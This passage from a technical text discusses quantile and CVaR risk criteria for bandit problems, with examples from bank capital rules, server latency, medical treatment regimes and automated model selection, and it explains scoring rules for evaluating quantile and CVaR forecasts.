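A limit can also apply to each round or only to the average over rounds. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.10, and a learner gives one patient a treatment with a risk of 0.05 and another patient a treatment with a risk of 0.15. The average meets the limit, but the second patient faced too much risk. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama therefore penalise every violation, whatever extra reward it brings, in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*. Their limit applies to an arm's mean risk, but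 the same penalty would work for a limit on a quantile.

### Bank capital

Bank regulation uses a tail measure as a constraint. A bank pursues profit but must hold enough capital to cover a specified measure of trading risk. For many years that measure was VaR at 99%, which corresponds to the 0.01-quantile of rewards. *Minimum Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, an international standard that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaced it with expected shortfall at 97.5%, or CVaR at τ = 0.025.

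The Committee's main reason was that VaR does not capture the size of losses in the tail. It lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% to keep measured risk broadly similar overall. For normally distributed losses with mean 0, VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The new measure is stricter when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, VaR is 4.54 and expected shortfall is 5.04. Because the 97.5% level was chosen to match an older rule, it would be a poor guide for a hospital or a factory.

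### Server response times

Operators of computer systems often look at the 95th or 99th percentile of response times, which correspond to the 0.05- and 0.01-quantiles of reward if the reward is the negative delay. In the server example of Nikolakakis and colleagues, the aim is to find the slowest server, meaning the one with the highest 95th percentile.

High percentiles matter because one task often depends on many servers, so rare delays add up just as rare losses do over many rounds. If a web page needs answers from 100 servers, and each is slow 1% of the time independently of the others, about 63% of pages wait for a slow answer. To keep that share to 5%, the operator should look at the 99.95th percentile of each server's response time. The right level for a component therefore depends on the target for the whole system and the number of components.

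If the operator has promised an answer within a fixed time, a constraint is more natural. The operator can then pick the cheapest server that meets the deadline often enough, since a faster one may bring no benefit.

### Treatments that must work for most patients

Nikolakakis and colleagues also give a medical example, where the goal is to find the strain of an illness against which a treatment is most effective in at least 90% of patients. The level is τ = 0.1 because the guarantee should cover 90% of patients.

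Statisticians have applied the same idea to treatment rules, which assign treatments according to patients' characteristics. In *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025) regard maximising a low quantile as fairer than maximising the average, because it favours patients who would otherwise do relatively badly. They recommend the median for its robustness to extreme values, and quantiles in general for ordered outcomes such as cancer stages.

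Their method turns the objective into a series of threshold problems. For a candidate outcome q, it finds the rule that brings the largest share of patients above q. If that share is more than 1 − τ, the method tries a higher q, and if it is less, a lower one. An earlier method, which searched directly for the rule with the best quantile, missed the best rule 61.5% of the time in one simulation by Xia and colleagues.

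The fairness argument is limited because a quantile rule helps patients who can be lifted past the quantile, and they may not be the worst off. Suppose 5% of patients will do badly under either treatment, but much worse under one of them. If few other patients do badly, giving this group the worse treatment leaves the 0.1-quantile of all outcomes unchanged. Xia and colleagues suggest choosing the rule with the highest mean among rules with the same quantile. That would give the 5% the better treatment, but only if the quantiles tie exactly.

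In *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Lei and Qu (2026) develop rules for choosing among several treatments at two successive stages. The rules maximise a quantile of the total benefit while limiting the average burden of each side effect. David and colleagues instead use the mean as the objective and the quantile as the constraint.

For depression, Lei and Qu recommend a low quantile. In a large trial they cite, remission rates over four successive treatment steps were 36.8%, 30.6%, 13.7% and 13.0%, so a good average can hide many patients who hardly improve. Side effects need separate limits because they differ widely between drugs. One study found adverse sexual effects in 73% of patients on a common class of antidepressants and in 14% of those on bupropion.

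For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they suggest that a high quantile may be appropriate when the aim is strong short-term recovery. That choice is harder to defend, because a treatment after which 30% of patients recover fully and 70% die has an excellent 0.75-quantile. The limits on dangerously low blood pressure and other warning signs reduce this problem, but they apply to averages over all patients, so a rule can satisfy them while a few patients do very badly.

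Ideally, the limits come from clinical safety requirements. Where no threshold exists, Lei and Qu set each limit at 85% of the average burden observed in the data. This 15% reduction may be too small if current practice is dangerous, or impossible if it is already good. They also offer a version without fixed limits, which maximises a quantile of the benefit minus a penalty for side effects. The penalty rises faster as the burden grows.

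Lei and Qu also describe a 2023 method by Fang, Wang and Wang that maximises the average outcome subject to a condition on the lower tail. It sets a minimum for the worse-off patients and still counts further gains to everyone else.

### When only the best result counts

A high quantile makes sense when the learner can discard all but its best result. In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) study how to choose a machine-learning model automatically. Each arm is a class of models, each pull tries one configuration from that class, and the reward is that configuration's measured performance. The user keeps only the best model found, so poor trials waste computing time but do no other harm.

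The number of trials determines the level. If T pulls of an arm are independent and the rewards are continuous, the best of them is at most x with probability F(x)^T. Setting this to one half shows that

the median of the best of T rewards = the arm's quantile at level 2^(−1/T).

For ten trials the level is about 0.93, and for 200 it is about 0.997. Suppose one class gives accuracies spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.85, and another between 0.60 and 0.90. The first has the higher mean, 0.825 against 0.75, and also the higher median best result for up to three trials. From four trials on, the second has the higher median best result, which at four trials is 0.852 against 0.842.

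The calculation is only approximate for real systems, which use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Rezaei Balef and colleagues report that a 2024 method maximised quantiles instead of the maximum because existing algorithms for finding the best maximum worked poorly on this task. David and Shimkin give a theoretical reason to prefer a quantile: finding the arm with the best maximum requires assumptions about the tails.

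In model selection, such assumptions may be reasonable. Rezaei Balef and colleagues examined four benchmarks and found that performance was bounded, with many configurations close to the best in their class. Their algorithm therefore pulls the arm with the largest value of

best reward so far + (α log t / n)²,

where t is the round, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and α controls exploration. The added term shrinks as 1/n², faster than the usual margin for a mean, because the best result approaches its limit quickly when many rewards are near the top. The algorithm did better than earlier approaches on the benchmarks.

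### Checking the chosen arm afterwards

When an arm is selected for its high estimate, that estimate is likely to be too high by chance, so the user should check it on fresh rewards. For a quantile, the simplest check is to count how many rewards fall below it. If the reported 0.1-quantile is 2, at most about 10% of later rewards should be below 2.

Counting is not enough to compare forecasters when the distribution changes from day to day. A forecaster could announce an absurdly low quantile on nine days out of ten and an absurdly high one on the tenth. About 10% of outcomes would fall below the forecast, as they should, but the forecasts would be useless. A scoring rule solves this problem by charging a penalty that depends on each forecast and its outcome. For a forecast q of the τ-quantile and an outcome x, the penalty is

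τ × (x − q) if x is at least q, and (1 − τ) × (q − x) if x is below q.

The true quantile minimises the average pinball loss, as in Manski's account of quantiles as best predictions. Statisticians call a functional elicitable if only its true value minimises the average of some scoring rule. Squared error elicits the mean, and pinball loss elicits a quantile wherever that quantile is unique.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that CVaR is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule always gives the true CVaR the lowest average penalty. In an earlier example, two arms each have a CVaR of 2, but their equal mixture has a CVaR of 1.2. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 2 would have the lowest average penalty for each arm and therefore also for the mixture, even though the mixture's CVaR is 1.2.

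Fissler and Ziegel proved in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, published in 2016, that CVaR can be scored together with the quantile at the same level. One suitable score, for which higher is better, follows from the formula for CVaR as the largest value over a threshold. For a quantile forecast q, a CVaR forecast c and an outcome x, it is

e^c × (1 + q − max(q − x, 0)/τ − c).

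For any c, the average score is highest when q is the true quantile, because that q maximizes the average of q − max(q − x, 0)/τ, and the maximum is the CVaR. With that q, the average score is e^c × (1 + CVaR − c), which is highest when c equals the CVaR. A user who wants to compare CVaR forecasts should therefore ask for the quantile as well.

This matters more for banks than for the bandit problems considered here. A bank's portfolio and the market change every day, so each forecast has only one outcome. An arm has a fixed reward distribution, so the user can pull the arm a thousand times and average the worst fraction τ of the rewards. That estimate still needs an assumption about the tails. A good forecast score can't show that the chosen arm was the best, because checking that also requires rewards from the other arms.

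The Basel rules use expected shortfall to determine capital but still use VaR to check banks' models. Supervisors count the days in a year on which a bank's loss exceeds its 99% VaR forecast. With 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 such days on average, and the capital requirement starts to rise at five. A year of data is too little to test such an extreme level well. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching five, while a model that underestimates risk, with losses exceeding its forecast on 2% of days, has about a 44% chance of staying below five.

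### Do people choose by quantiles?

De Castro, Galvao, Noussair and Qiao tested this experimentally in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (2022). Participants first chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers fitted a quantile model and an expected-utility model to the choices. Participants then picked a decision rule from a menu. The quantile model did better than expected utility for 30% to 55% of participants. Most participants were risk-averse under both models, women more so than men.

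Quantile preferences are therefore common enough to take seriously, but far from universal. The comparison also covered only two models, so a better fit for the quantile model does not rule out CVaR or some other criterion. People who choose laboratory lotteries by a quantile may want a different criterion, or a different quantile level, for medical treatment.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) proposes inferring a person's risk objective from a series of choices between two portfolios. One of its sample questions can distinguish a quantile maximiser from a CVaR maximiser. The table gives that question's figures as rewards, and the CVaRs are calculated by assuming that losses are spread evenly between the listed points.

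| Objective | First portfolio | Second portfolio | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | −0.5 | First |
| 0.1-quantile | −9 | −9.5 | First |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −11 | −9.75 | Second |
| Worst outcome | −13 | −10 | Second |

The method starts with a list of candidate objectives, all equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.55 if that objective would have led to the same choice and by 0.45 if not. The next question is usually the one that best separates the two leading candidates. A mistaken answer has little effect because a single answer changes their relative weight by a factor of only 1.22. If a person follows the true objective 60% of the time, 100 questions that separate it from a rival will produce about 20 more answers for it than against it. The true objective is then about 55 times as likely as the rival.

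Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated choosers, using share data from 100 large American companies. The method usually identified the chooser's objective within about 100 questions, even when the chooser followed that objective only 60% of the time. Real people may tire before then, and their mistakes may follow a pattern that the simulations lack.

The method can also choose only from its list of candidate objectives. When the simulated chooser maximised CVaR at 0.05, which was not on the list, the method settled on CVaR at 0.1 and gave it a weight close to 1. Liu and colleagues count this as a success because the two objectives are similar. But a user can't tell from the high weight that the true objective is missing, and a difference in level can change which arm is best. The only quantile levels on the list were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so someone concerned with the worst 1% of outcomes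 would have been matched with a less cautious quantile or a different kind of objective.
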